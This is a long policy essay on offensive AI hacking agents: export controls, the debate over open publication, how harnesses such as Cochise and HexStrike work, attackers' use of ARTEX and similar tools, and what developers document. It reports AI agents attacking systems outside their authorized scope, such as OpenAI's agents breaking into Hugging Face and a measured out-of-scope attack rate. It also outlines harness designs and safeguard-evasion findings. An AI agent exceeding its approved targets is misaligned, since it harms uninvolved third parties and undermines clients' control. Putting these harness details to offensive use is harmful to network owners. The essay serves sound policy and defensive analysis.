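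China, which is outside Wassenaar, published its own draft controls on October 16, 2026. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times, the draft adds 14 prohibited and 26 restricted technologies, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. The prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ban on agents therefore depends on whom an agent serves. A Chinese company's agent for breaking into networks wouldn't fall under that ban because of its capability alone, although another entry might cover it.

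Chinese officials distinguish between transferring technology and providing access to a service. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft leaves some digital services outside the controls on large models. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Chinese model weights that anyone can already download would therefore stay available. It is less clear whether a developer would have to go through the simplified process before publishing a new release.

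Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. But a consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) said exporters had to register immediately, even for exports already under way, while the ministries were still taking comments on the draft until November 15.

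### Three cases

**A harness on a public repository.** An American student writes a harness that lets any model scan a network, exploit the vulnerabilities it finds and report the results, then posts the code publicly. American export law almost certainly doesn't restrict this, because the code is published. If the code contains encryption, the student may have to notify the government first. Sending a private draft to a friend in Beijing could count as an export, but sending it to a foreign co-author with the intention of publishing it generally doesn't.

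Under the Budapest Convention, posting the code counts as making it available, but a harness built for authorized tests isn't primarily for crime, and the student doesn't intend any. The answer would change if the harness came with a ransomware module and instructions for collecting payment. British law is riskier for the student. Attackers have already used public penetration-testing tools with an agent, and a student who has read about that might be said to believe that someone will misuse the harness. The Act doesn't explain how to apply "likely" to a program with thousands of anonymous users, most of them honest. This is probably the most important unsettled question for people who publish such code in Britain.

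Suppose a company in California runs an offensive agent on its own servers, and a customer in Vietnam directs it through a website. According to the Bureau's guidance, running penetration-testing software from an American server isn't an export, and the rules don't cover services. On that reading, the company needs no licence to let the customer use the agent, although the June directive against Anthropic treated access very differently.

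Some of the agent's answers may be controlled. An exploit it sends the customer isn't, but an unpublished explanation of how to develop such exploits may be controlled technology, unless the customer is responsible for fixing the flaw. If the agent writes a custom program for directing malware and the customer downloads it, the company may have exported controlled software without any employee knowing that the program existed. The Bureau wrote its guidance for human testers who know what they are sending, and didn't address this situation. EU law, which would apply to a European host, counts making software available electronically to people outside the Union as an export, but it is unclear whether this includes letting them use a program without downloading it.

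Criminal liability depends on what each person intended. A customer who deliberately uses the agent to break into a bank commits an ordinary computer crime. The host normally doesn't, and its vetting and filters are evidence of good faith. Intent is harder to show if an honest customer sets a proper scope and the agent attacks another company anyway, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Illegal access under the Convention has to be intentional, and the Council of Europe's commentary leaves the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law. A prosecutor might argue that the customer ran the agent knowing it could go outside that scope. That sounds more like recklessness than intent, so in many countries the victim might have to sue for damages instead.

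**Fine-tuned weights sold privately.** A small American firm fine-tunes a public open-weight model to write exploits that antivirus programs miss, then sells the new weights to a few buyers who promise not to share them. The original model fell outside the rules because it was published, but the firm's version has not been published. Of the three cases, this is the strongest candidate for control under Wassenaar, because the firm modified the model specifically to generate intrusion software.

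It is unclear whether the export rules treat a model's weights as software or technology. The weights may not count as "software" because a computer needs other code to run them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a separate entry for the weights of the most powerful closed models and classed them as technology, but in May it announced that it would rescind that rule. If the firm's weights are software, they are controlled only if they meet the "specially designed or modified" test, and the Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't apply to them. If they are technology, the firm can use that exemption when the buyer needs the weights to fix flaws.

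Either way, ACE would let the firm sell to a private company in Brazil without a licence, unless it had reason to know that the buyer planned unauthorized attacks. A sale to the Chinese government would need a licence. A sale to an American criminal within the United States wouldn't be an export, and prosecutors would have to show what the firm intended. Intent might be easy to prove if the firm had advertised the weights on a criminal forum as good for ransomware. A firm that sold to anyone who paid, without asking questions, would be harder to convict in a country that had adopted only the EU's minimum rules, because prosecutors would need to prove direct intent. In Britain, they could try to prove that the firm believed its customers were likely to commit crimes.

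## The case for publishing offensive agents openly

A developer who posts a harness publicly has fewer legal duties than one who sells it to a few buyers. Advocates of open publication support this difference, arguing that restrictions keep offensive agents away from small defenders but not from attackers, who can write their own. The harness published with *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) has a core of 630 lines of Python and can take over a practice network of Windows servers. A criminal group with one competent programmer could probably produce something similar, especially now that AI writes so much code.

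Defenders without a contract, on the other hand, often have nobody to write a harness. The five-person testing firm would have to wait at least three weeks for Anthropic's approval before its first paid test, and might be refused. With a public harness and a model that anyone can rent, it could start the same afternoon. Cochise running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost only $1.75 an hour on average, or about 11 cents for each account it took over. If the firm ran an open-weight model on its own machines, its clients' passwords would stay in the office, and no government order could switch the agent off.

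Anyone can also inspect published code. A tester can check that an agent doesn't send a client's data elsewhere, and a defender can learn what its attacks look like and write rules to detect them. In *Cyberspike Villager*, Regalado and Rousseau (2025) analyzed a Chinese agent that its developers had posted on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They found that the agent did its work on temporary machines that deleted themselves and their logs after 24 hours. If the developers had sold Villager privately, outsiders might have learned this only after a break-in.

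Published tools also let researchers check one another's results, which outsiders mostly couldn't do with Project Glasswing. Happe and Cito released logs of their test runs along with the harness. A student can use the logs to replay an attack without setting up the practice network, which takes up about 190 GB of disk space. Anyone who does set it up can swap in another model and compare the results.

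But Happe and Cito also give a reason to doubt that attackers will always build their own tools. They expect their code to help attackers very little, because attackers typically use off-the-shelf tools instead of writing new ones. If that is right, it matters which tools are readily available.

### Metasploit

Security researchers had much the same argument about Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits that H. D. Moore released in 2003. Critics feared that it would arm people who couldn't write exploits themselves. Supporters answered that companies ignore a flaw until somebody shows them a working attack. Both sides were partly right. Metasploit became a standard tool for penetration testing and teaching, and criminals use it too.

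There is little good evidence about Metasploit's overall effect. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public model that estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, treats an exploit in Metasploit as a sign of higher risk. That doesn't show that Metasploit causes attacks, because its contributors tend to write exploits for the flaws most useful to an intruder, and attackers would want those even without Metasploit. It is at least as hard to count the flaws that companies fixed sooner because a tester had demonstrated them.

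Some other public releases look worse. AsyncRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer, appeared on GitHub in 2019, and Regalado and Rousseau say it has been a preferred tool of attackers ever since. Charging for a tool doesn't reliably keep it from criminals either. Their main warning about Villager is that attackers could adopt it widely, as they did Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for professional testers.

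Metasploit is also an imperfect precedent for agents. Muhammad Osama, who developed an open-source agent called HexStrike AI, accepted the comparison in iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, but said that his software was "giving life to hacking tools". A Metasploit user has to choose an exploit and know what to do once it works, whereas an agent can make those choices. A Metasploit exploit also stops working on a machine once the owner patches it, while an agent's harness isn't tied to any one flaw and becomes more dangerous whenever its user connects a better model.

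### How the published agents work

HexStrike AI users supply their own language model, such as Claude or GPT, and connect it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to call outside programs. According to SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025), HexStrike gives the model more than 150 security tools, turns plain-language requests into sequences of steps, and retries steps that fail. It also has more than a dozen specialized agents for jobs such as writing exploits. Osama published it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the code for any purpose. The documentation tells users to get permission before testing a system.

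ARTEX, which appeared on GitHub in the summer of 2026, needs less direction. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes how a user states a goal in ordinary language and several agents turn it into commands, with little human input after that. ARTEX also relies on outside models and can use Claude, GPT, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Its developer said it was for authorized testing within a defined scope.

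Cochise has a simpler structure. It assumes that an intruder already controls one Linux machine inside the target network. A planner keeps a list of tasks, picks the next one and passes it to an executor, which runs commands on the Linux machine, reads the results and corrects its own mistakes. When the executor finishes or runs out of turns, it sends back a summary. Cochise then discards that executor and starts a new one for the next task, which keeps the model's working memory small during attacks that last for hours. Happe and Cito say they released Cochise for reproducible research and not as an operational attack tool.

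The software doesn't enforce the warnings about permission, so anybody can download the code and ignore them. Developers can't easily make the warnings legally binding either. A licence that banned offensive use wouldn't count as open source under the usual definition, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular purposes.

### How much the harness adds

If an agent's capability comes almost entirely from its model, publishing the harness does little harm and restricting it achieves little. The harness clearly mattered in the 2025 test on the university network, where GPT-5 did much better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent. Newer evidence suggests that how much the harness matters depends on how good the model is.

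In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models look for flaws in a real product's code. The flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have memorized them from published reports. Each model got a minimal prompt in one condition and, in the other, a detailed security prompt and a map of the code showing which functions call which and where attackers could feed in data. Each model rechecked its own findings, and the researchers then weighted the remaining ones by severity.

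| Model | Change in weighted findings with the fuller harness |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-tier open-weight model | +36% |
| Composer 2.5, a strong low-cost model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, the frontier model in the test | +2% |

The 2% difference is within the variation between runs, although GPT-5.5 raised fewer false alarms with the fuller harness. Because the prompt and the map changed together, the table doesn't show which of them helped. The experiment also covered only one codebase, and finding flaws is a different task from breaking into a network.

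A good harness can even make a weak model outperform stronger ones. An ordinary agent running on DeepSeek 3.1 was among the worst on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known flaws. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports that the same model beat every baseline agent by at least 53% when run with PAGENT, a harness that helps a model write inputs that trigger such flaws. Any input that crashed the program counted as a success, though a crash is still some way from a usable exploit.

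Strong models seem to need much less harness code. Cochise has 630 lines, while other open-source harnesses have far more, up to 9,100 in the core of one called CAI. With Cochise, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash each took over all three parts of the practice network in three of five runs. The network had common Windows weaknesses, much like a badly maintained small company's. Some structure still helped, since in pilot runs an even simpler harness made for ordinary programming got into the network but failed to go much further.

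Research on programming tasks supports the same conclusion. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the older GPT-4o solved from 23.2% to 38.8% of a set of coding problems, depending on its harness. The newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and some of that gap may be due to differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

Happe and Cito argue that a minimal harness adds little danger, because the offensive ability comes from the model. That is fairly convincing for the best models, but attackers often use cheaper ones. The FBI says DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common on the attackers' ARTEX installations that investigators examined, because they were capable and cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when someone described the work as penetration testing. A better harness may make models like these much more capable,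 so withholding one could still slow some attackers. Withholding it would also hurt a small clinic's security team that can only get the same models. Both effects should shrink as cheap models improve.

### What attackers have done with published agents

The first reports of misuse, in September 2025, rested on weak evidence. Check Point, which sells security products, reported that criminals had begun using HexStrike against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages traffic to company networks. It had observed people on criminal forums discussing the use of HexStrike, but several headlines said that the tool had been "abused" for these attacks. Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) attributes the claim that HexStrike reduced exploitation time to the attackers themselves, who have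 reasons to boast on criminal forums.

The reported dates also seem inconsistent. Check Point said the discussion took place within hours of HexStrike's release, but according to SC Media's dates, that version came out about a week before the Citrix flaws became public. Attackers were already exploiting at least one of the flaws when Citrix disclosed it, so they didn't need HexStrike to do so.

Osama, HexStrike's publisher, replied on LinkedIn that the software was meant for defenders, testers and researchers, and "not to fuel malicious activity". He told iTnews that attackers would use such tools to exploit flaws sooner after disclosure, and that defenders could use the same technology to detect attacks and patch faster. He kept the code public and was working on a new version.

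Better evidence came eight months later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that a suspected China-linked group used HexStrike and another open-source agent, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike mapped the targets' systems, and Strix looked for flaws and checked whether they were real. Google doesn't say whether the group got in.

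Regalado and Rousseau's report on Villager had no victims in it either. They work for Straiker, a company that sells security products for businesses that build and use AI agents, and they documented several things directly:

- People had downloaded Villager 10,030 times in two months.
- The code connected DeepSeek's model to Kali Linux, a free operating system packed with hacking tools.
- An earlier product from the same group, Cyberspike, had AsyncRAT inside it.
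- Somebody had uploaded Cyberspike's tools to VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files.

They inferred from this that AI-run attack tools were "already deployed in the wild". But an upload to VirusTotal shows only that somebody had the file, and download counts include downloads by researchers and automated copying. The self-deleting machines look more suspicious, since an honest tester normally needs logs to write a report, although programmers often use disposable machines for ordinary reasons. Cyberspike doesn't seem to have answered the report publicly. The Hacker News (2025) found from archived web pages that Cyberspike had marketed its earlier product as a way for organizations to test and strengthen their defences.

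In early 2026 an investigation linked a public agent, CyberStrikeAI, to an actual attack campaign. A suspected Russian-speaking attacker was scanning the internet for vulnerable Fortinet FortiGate devices, which protect many company networks. The security firm Team Cymru detected CyberStrikeAI at an internet address the attacker used (The Hacker News, 2026). Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* quotes the project's own description, which lists more than 100 built-in security tools and does not mention crime. This evidence is much stronger than forum posts because it connects the software to a machine used in the attacks.

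The evidence about ARTEX is stronger still. The FBI reports that various attackers have used it since at least August 2026, and that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about some 67,000 people. Attackers also used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise's cloud backup service. According to the FBI's document, this gave them access to more than 2,250 downstream customers' systems, but the text of the alert in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems. The number of successful break-ins may therefore be much lower.

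ARTEX's developer said in October that malicious people had abused the tool, but denied responsibility for their crimes and took the repository down (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*).

Some of these attackers would surely have managed without ARTEX. Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, who could presumably have written their own harness. But the FBI says ARTEX lets people with very little technical skill run complicated attacks on several targets at once. Without a free, finished tool, they might not attack at all, so the claim that attackers will build their own agents anyway is weakest for them.

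### What code hosts can enforce

Since 2021, the rules of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, have explicitly allowed exploits and other dual-use security work. They forbid using the site itself to carry out attacks, such as by delivering malware from it. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict dual-use code, usually by requiring people to log in to see it. It removes the code only as a last resort. On a strict reading of these rules, ARTEX may not have qualified for removal, because attackers ran it on their own servers.

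A host can remove many copies of a project at once. GitHub tracks forks, the copies users make with its copying button. When an owner deletes a public project, GitHub leaves other people's forks online, but it can also act against the whole network of forks. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a copyright notice about four files in a tool for unlocking paid features of a gaming app. GitHub applied the notice to more than 100,000 copies. Such a notice would rarely work against an open-source agent, because the licence already permits copying, so GitHub would have to act under its own rules.

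Even then, it couldn't reach copies on other sites or people's machines, or easily find one uploaded under a new name. Hosts can also be slow. The owner of a small software business wrote in Successful Software's *Github has not removed malicious imitation software after 3 weeks* (2026) that GitHub had left up an imitation of his product more than three weeks after he reported it, although scans showed signs of malware. This is one complaint, but an agent can spread widely in that time.

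The ARTEX case suggests that late removal achieves little. Cox (2026), in *The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere*, spoke to several people still offering it to anyone after the developer withdrew it. The FBI lists archived copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. About four weeks after the withdrawal, Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 machines with ARTEX control panels visible from the public internet. By December, researchers had identified 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

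The researchers counted internet addresses, so they could have counted one installation several times if it moved between addresses. Some of the panels may belong to honest testers or to researchers studying ARTEX, and news coverage of the attacks probably attracted new users too. Still, about 90% of the known panels appeared when the original was no longer available, so the withdrawal didn't stop people from getting it.

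With a gated download, the host would check people before they get the first copy. It could require a verified identity and record who downloaded the code. But once an approved user shares a copy, the developer can do little except cut that user off from updates and perhaps sue for breach of the terms. Gating is therefore most useful for software that needs frequent updates or depends on a server the developer controls.

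Delaying publication works well for a single exploit, because the exploit is much less useful to attackers once the software's maker has released a patch and people have installed it. No patch does this to a harness, but its developer could still use the delay to give security companies an early copy, so that they can learn to recognize its traffic. ARTEX's attacks are noisy enough to set off alarms, according to the FBI, but they move so quickly that defenders have little time to respond. Having better detection rules on the first day might help somewhat, but the delay wouldn't stop anyone from using the harness after publication.

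A developer can also publish a harness without its riskiest parts. Cochise has no way to get into a network from outside, and Happe and Cito keep its code on a separate machine so that the agent can't alter its settings or logs. But the executor can run any command, and the Linux machine it uses comes with common attack tools. Someone with a capable model could probably add the missing steps fairly easily.

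Developers could leave out features that honest testers rarely need, such as Villager's automatic deletion of logs. An attacker could restore this feature with a few lines of code, but the unskilled users who benefit most from a finished tool might not think to do it. Researchers who only want to study how agents behave can publish recorded runs and keep the harness private. Attackers could learn some useful techniques from the recordings, but the recordings couldn't attack anything by themselves.

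## What to document about an offensive agent, and for whom

People outside the developer's company need several kinds of documentation besides recorded runs. A clinic that hires a testing firm wants to know whether the firm's agent might stray from the booking site onto the machines that hold patient records. An insurer might want to know how often the agent has strayed like this. Supporters of full documentation argue that without it, buyers, evaluators and regulators have to take the developer's word. Others would withhold more, and point out that attackers could use some of the same details as instructions.

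Both sides have a point, but about different details. OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-5.6-Cyber completes offensive requests shows criminals that the model would be worth having, but doesn't help them get it. The same figure for an open-weight model might lead attackers to choose it, since the FBI thinks ARTEX's users liked DeepSeek's Flash models partly because they lacked obvious safeguards. But anyone who has downloaded a model can find out in an afternoon what it refuses, so hiding the figure would mostly keep it from honest buyers. A transcript of an agent getting past a particular filter is much more dangerous because an attacker can copy what the agent did, and so is a description of an unpatched flaw.

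### Four kinds of reader

The public includes attackers, so a developer should assume they will read whatever it publishes. It also includes people who never chose to deal with the agent, such as the owner of a network it attacks by mistake. These people need to know roughly what the agent can do and whom to call.

Customers also need to know how the developer got its test results. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better. The same table lists a score of 67.6% for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", which a customer with the ordinary filters shouldn't expect to match.

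A developer may want to give customers some warnings and settings that it doesn't publish. But a document that goes to hundreds of organizations will probably leak, so it should contain only what the developer could tolerate attackers seeing.

Evaluators need to run the agent as well as read about it. They want a version with the filters off, complete logs, including failures, and the rules for grading each test. Because there are few evaluators, a developer can share this material under a confidentiality agreement. But if the agreement also lets the developer decide what evaluators may publish, the public learns much less from their work.

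Governments can compare a developer's results with intelligence that nobody else has, and can investigate after an accident. Some also employ hackers, so a developer that reports an unpatched flaw to a government agency has some reason to worry that the agency will exploit it. The developer should tell the software's maker at the same time or earlier.

### What current rules ask for

The main public document is the system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. AI companies began publishing these voluntarily and still decide most of what goes into them. Some cards are detailed. For example, OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 card using more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards for many kinds of request.

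A developer can also correct a card after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the alignment section six days later. The company clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and added that seeing no failures in a test doesn't establish that the model is reliable. A dated change log records the revision, so a customer who approved Astra based on the first version can see what changed.

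The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them one way to comply. The Code's documentation form already marks which items go to companies that build on the model and which go only to regulators. Developers have to publish very little of the form.

The Code has further rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer must send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. Every report must address four risks, one of which is "cyber offence". The Code defines this as the risk that a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automating the discovery of flaws or making attacks much easier for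 unskilled people. The report explains how the developer tested for this risk and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer has to publish at most a summary, and only where that would help people assess or reduce the risk. It may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken its safeguards.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more but covers fewer models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. When they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" one, they must publish its intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

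SB 53 defines "catastrophic" narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply while publishing nothing about ordinary ransomware or about an agent that sometimes attacks a clinic it wasn't meant to target. The law's redaction rules are sensible. A developer may redact details to protect security or trade secrets, but must describe the kind of information removed, justify the removal, and keep the full version for five years.

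SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so outsiders can check their conduct against those frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI cited its safety report on the model, which says the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It may have been right, but it was clarifying the rule in the same document it used to show compliance. In September the group complained again, this time about the Astra releases, claiming that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss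 of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Accidents can fall outside the law. KQED reported that the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents was not covered by SB 53. One probable reason is that the law makes losing control of a model reportable mainly when someone is killed or hurt. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the break-in, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

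In January 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, issued voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, with an appendix on cyber risk. It recommends that developers decide in advance how much misuse risk they will accept, measure the model against that limit, and publish their findings without details that would help someone misuse the model.

### Rules for models and rules for agents

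All of these instruments are mainly about models, and an agent's harness often comes from a different developer.

| Instrument | Who documents | Who reads it | Does it cover a separate harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency rules | Signatories that make general-purpose models | Regulators; companies that build on the model | No |
| EU Code, safety rules | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Only through tests of the model |
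| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The public; state officials for incidents | No |
| NIST draft guidance | Mainly model developers, voluntarily | The public and others the developer chooses | Barely |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Makers of commercial software | Customers and regulators | Yes, but mostly for flaws in the harness itself |

The Code's safety rules come closest to covering what an agent can do to others. Under these rules, developers should test a model with realistic tools and software around it, because a model tested through a chat window alone would look less dangerous than it is. If Anthropic tests Claude in a strong harness, readers may learn a good deal from its report about Claude agents in general.

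But the model rules don't apply to Muhammad Osama, who published HexStrike AI, because he didn't train a model. Happe and Cito had no such duties for Cochise either. Some combinations go undocumented even when large companies made both parts. For example, Yu and colleagues gave their testers a DeepSeek model paired with Claude Code, a combination that neither DeepSeek nor Anthropic had an obvious reason to test.

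The Cyber Resilience Act will require a company that sells a harness in the EU to state the harness's intended purpose, give a contact for reporting flaws, and warn users of foreseeable uses that could create serious security risks. This is useful, but the Act aims to protect products from attackers, so a harness could meet its requirements and still be extremely good at breaking into other people's networks. Volunteers who publish code without selling it mostly fall outside the Act.

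### What the AI Agent Index found

Developers can document their agents even when no law requires it. The best evidence on how many do comes from the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of public information about agents. The paper on its first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do and much less about safety.

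The current edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers fewer agents in more depth. The researchers selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each had to work with little supervision, be publicly available, handle general tasks and require no programming skill. It also had to be popular or come from an important developer. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documentation, websites, papers and demos, but didn't test the agents themselves. A second person checked each entry. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

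The AI Agent Index found no public information for 135 of its 240 entries on safety. According to its *Further Details*, 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. Thirteen agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, but developers had disclosed safety tests of the agent itself, rather than just the model inside it, for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that four of the 30 agents have formal safety documents, presumably these same four.

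A blank entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may have run tests and kept the results private, or shown them to customers. The figures date from December 31, 2025, before any of the releases that made offensive agents a political issue. The researchers changed the entry criteria and many of the fields between editions, so comparing the two doesn't show whether disclosure is improving.

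Offensive agents are mostly missing from the Index. It leaves out agents built for one field, which would exclude HexStrike and ARTEX. It also leaves out limited pre-releases, which would exclude most of what Glasswing's members used. It does include Codex and Claude Code, which people also use for security work. Their developers are among the best at disclosure, so the average offensive harness from a small team is probably documented worse than the Index suggests.

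### The system card promised for GPT-5.6-Cyber

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved customers on August 10, it said it would publish a system card with further evaluations "at a later date". It is unclear whether it did. In late November, the eight most recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page included a card for GPT-6 Cyber but none for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The list seems to have gone back only to about October, so a card published in August or September may no longer have appeared there.

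Customers did have the test results in OpenAI's announcement and a card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the underlying model, which OpenAI published as a preview on June 26 and updated on July 9. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less, so much of what the card reports about safeguards doesn't apply to it, and a buyer can learn very little from the card about how hard GPT-5.6-Cyber is to misuse.

OpenAI's reference page for programmers, *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, lists the price, the approval requirement and the amount of text the model can handle. It describes the name as an "alias" for the company's most advanced purpose-trained security models. Developers often use an alias so they can later point it to a newer version. If OpenAI did that here, a firm that tested the model in September might be running a different one in December without having changed anything. A test result should therefore name a fixed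 version.

The most important missing fact was probably how often the model attacks things it shouldn't. OpenAI didn't publish that rate, 5.51% of runs in its own test, until November. A testing firm deciding in August whether to run the model near a client's live systems would have wanted that number. OpenAI may not have built the test by then, and it advised customers from the start to keep agents away from sensitive production systems. But a firm can't judge from that advice how large the risk is, or whether it justifies the cost of a separate test environment.

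A late system card doesn't necessarily breach SB 53. The law lets a developer put the required information in any public document, and OpenAI's announcement contained some of it. OpenAI could also argue that the variant wasn't a "substantially modified" model, a term the law doesn't define, but that would be hard to argue when the variant completes nearly all the advanced offensive requests in a test and the original completes almost none. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI avoided the problem by linking to a system card on the day of release.

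### What researchers publish

Academic researchers have had a similar argument about their own agents. In April 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois published a study in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of only 15 known flaws. Without descriptions of the flaws, its success rate fell to 7%. The agent consisted of 91 lines of code and a prompt of about a thousand tokens. The researchers withheld the prompt at OpenAI's request and offered it to people who asked.

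This made the result hard to check. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that working exploits for many of the flaws were already online. The agent could search the web, so GPT-4 might have found these exploits instead of devising its own. Full logs of the runs would have largely settled the question, and an attacker would have gained little from logs of exploits that were already public.

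Several later projects, including ARTEMIS and Cochise, published more. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks from 2024, released its code and records of its runs. Its ethics statement argued that similar agents were already available and that policymakers needed evidence others could reproduce.

There is also less reason now to hide prompts, at least for the best models, because the frontier model that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested gained almost nothing from a fuller harness. Weaker models gained much more, so a researcher who finds an unusually good prompt for a cheap model still has some reason to keep it private.

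Security conferences now require authors to explain such choices. USENIX Security, one of the largest, asks for a discussion of ethics in each paper and expects authors to share their code and data. Authors who withhold either must say why. They write these statements themselves, and a reviewer who has never run the agent may struggle to judge a claim that releasing it would do little harm.

The Association for Computing Machinery, which runs another major security conference, CCS, lets reviewers examine software privately and award the paper a badge even if the code is never made public. This is useful for agents that are too risky to publish, because outsiders can see from the badge that someone independent has examined the agent. But the reviewers check the software against the paper and don't certify that the agent is safe or that withholding it was justified.

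### A sheet for an invented agent

Staufer and colleagues write that they know of no framework for documenting agents comparable to the cards in the two editions of their Index. The Index records only what is already public, so it can't show which information a developer should share privately. The sheet below is an illustrative attempt to do that for an offensive agent, not an existing standard.

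It describes an invented product, Ferret 2, which an invented company of 40 people sells to penetration testers. The company wrote the harness and rents the model from a larger developer. All the results are made up.

| Field | Entry | Reader | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Ferret 2.3 with a fixed version of the rented model; dated list of changes | Public | The results below hold only for this combination |
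| Capabilities tested: results | Took over 6 of 10 practice Windows networks without active defenders; 31% of reported flaws were false alarms | Public | Buyers can judge it, and attackers learn little they could use |
| Capabilities tested: records | Prompts, network designs and full transcripts | Restricted to evaluators | Transcripts contain working attack steps, and published tasks could end up in a model's training data |
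| Autonomy | Works for up to eight hours; asks a person before running an exploit or using a password it has found | Public | Clients should know when a person decides |
| Default limits | Attacks only addresses on a list the client has approved; never deletes data or floods a system | Public | Clients can hold the tester to these limits |
| How the limits work | Code and rules of the component that checks each target | Restricted to evaluators | Attackers could use them to find a way round |
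| Logging | Records every command, target and approval; the customer stores the logs for 90 days | Public | A client can ask for the logs after an accident |
| Logs from real tests | Commands, passwords and unfixed flaws | Restricted to the tester and the client | A leak would help someone break into the client's network |
| Permitted use | Tests with the owner's written permission; no resale or shared accounts | Public | Anyone who sees a violation can recognize and report it |
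| Known failures: summary | Attacked a machine outside the approved list in 4 of 200 test runs, usually after finding a shared password | Public | Owners of neighbouring systems bear this risk |
| Known failures: details | Two methods of disguising a forbidden address as an approved one | Restricted to evaluators and the model's developer until fixed | Anyone could copy them |
| Contact | A telephone number staffed day and night; the internet addresses that Ferret normally attacks from | Public | Somebody under attack by mistake needs help within minutes |
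| Revocation | The company can cancel a licence at any time; a running copy stops within a day | Public | Customers and victims should know that it isn't immediate |
| Revoked customers | Names, dates and evidence of misuse | Restricted to government investigators | The suspicion may be wrong, and publicity could warn a criminal |

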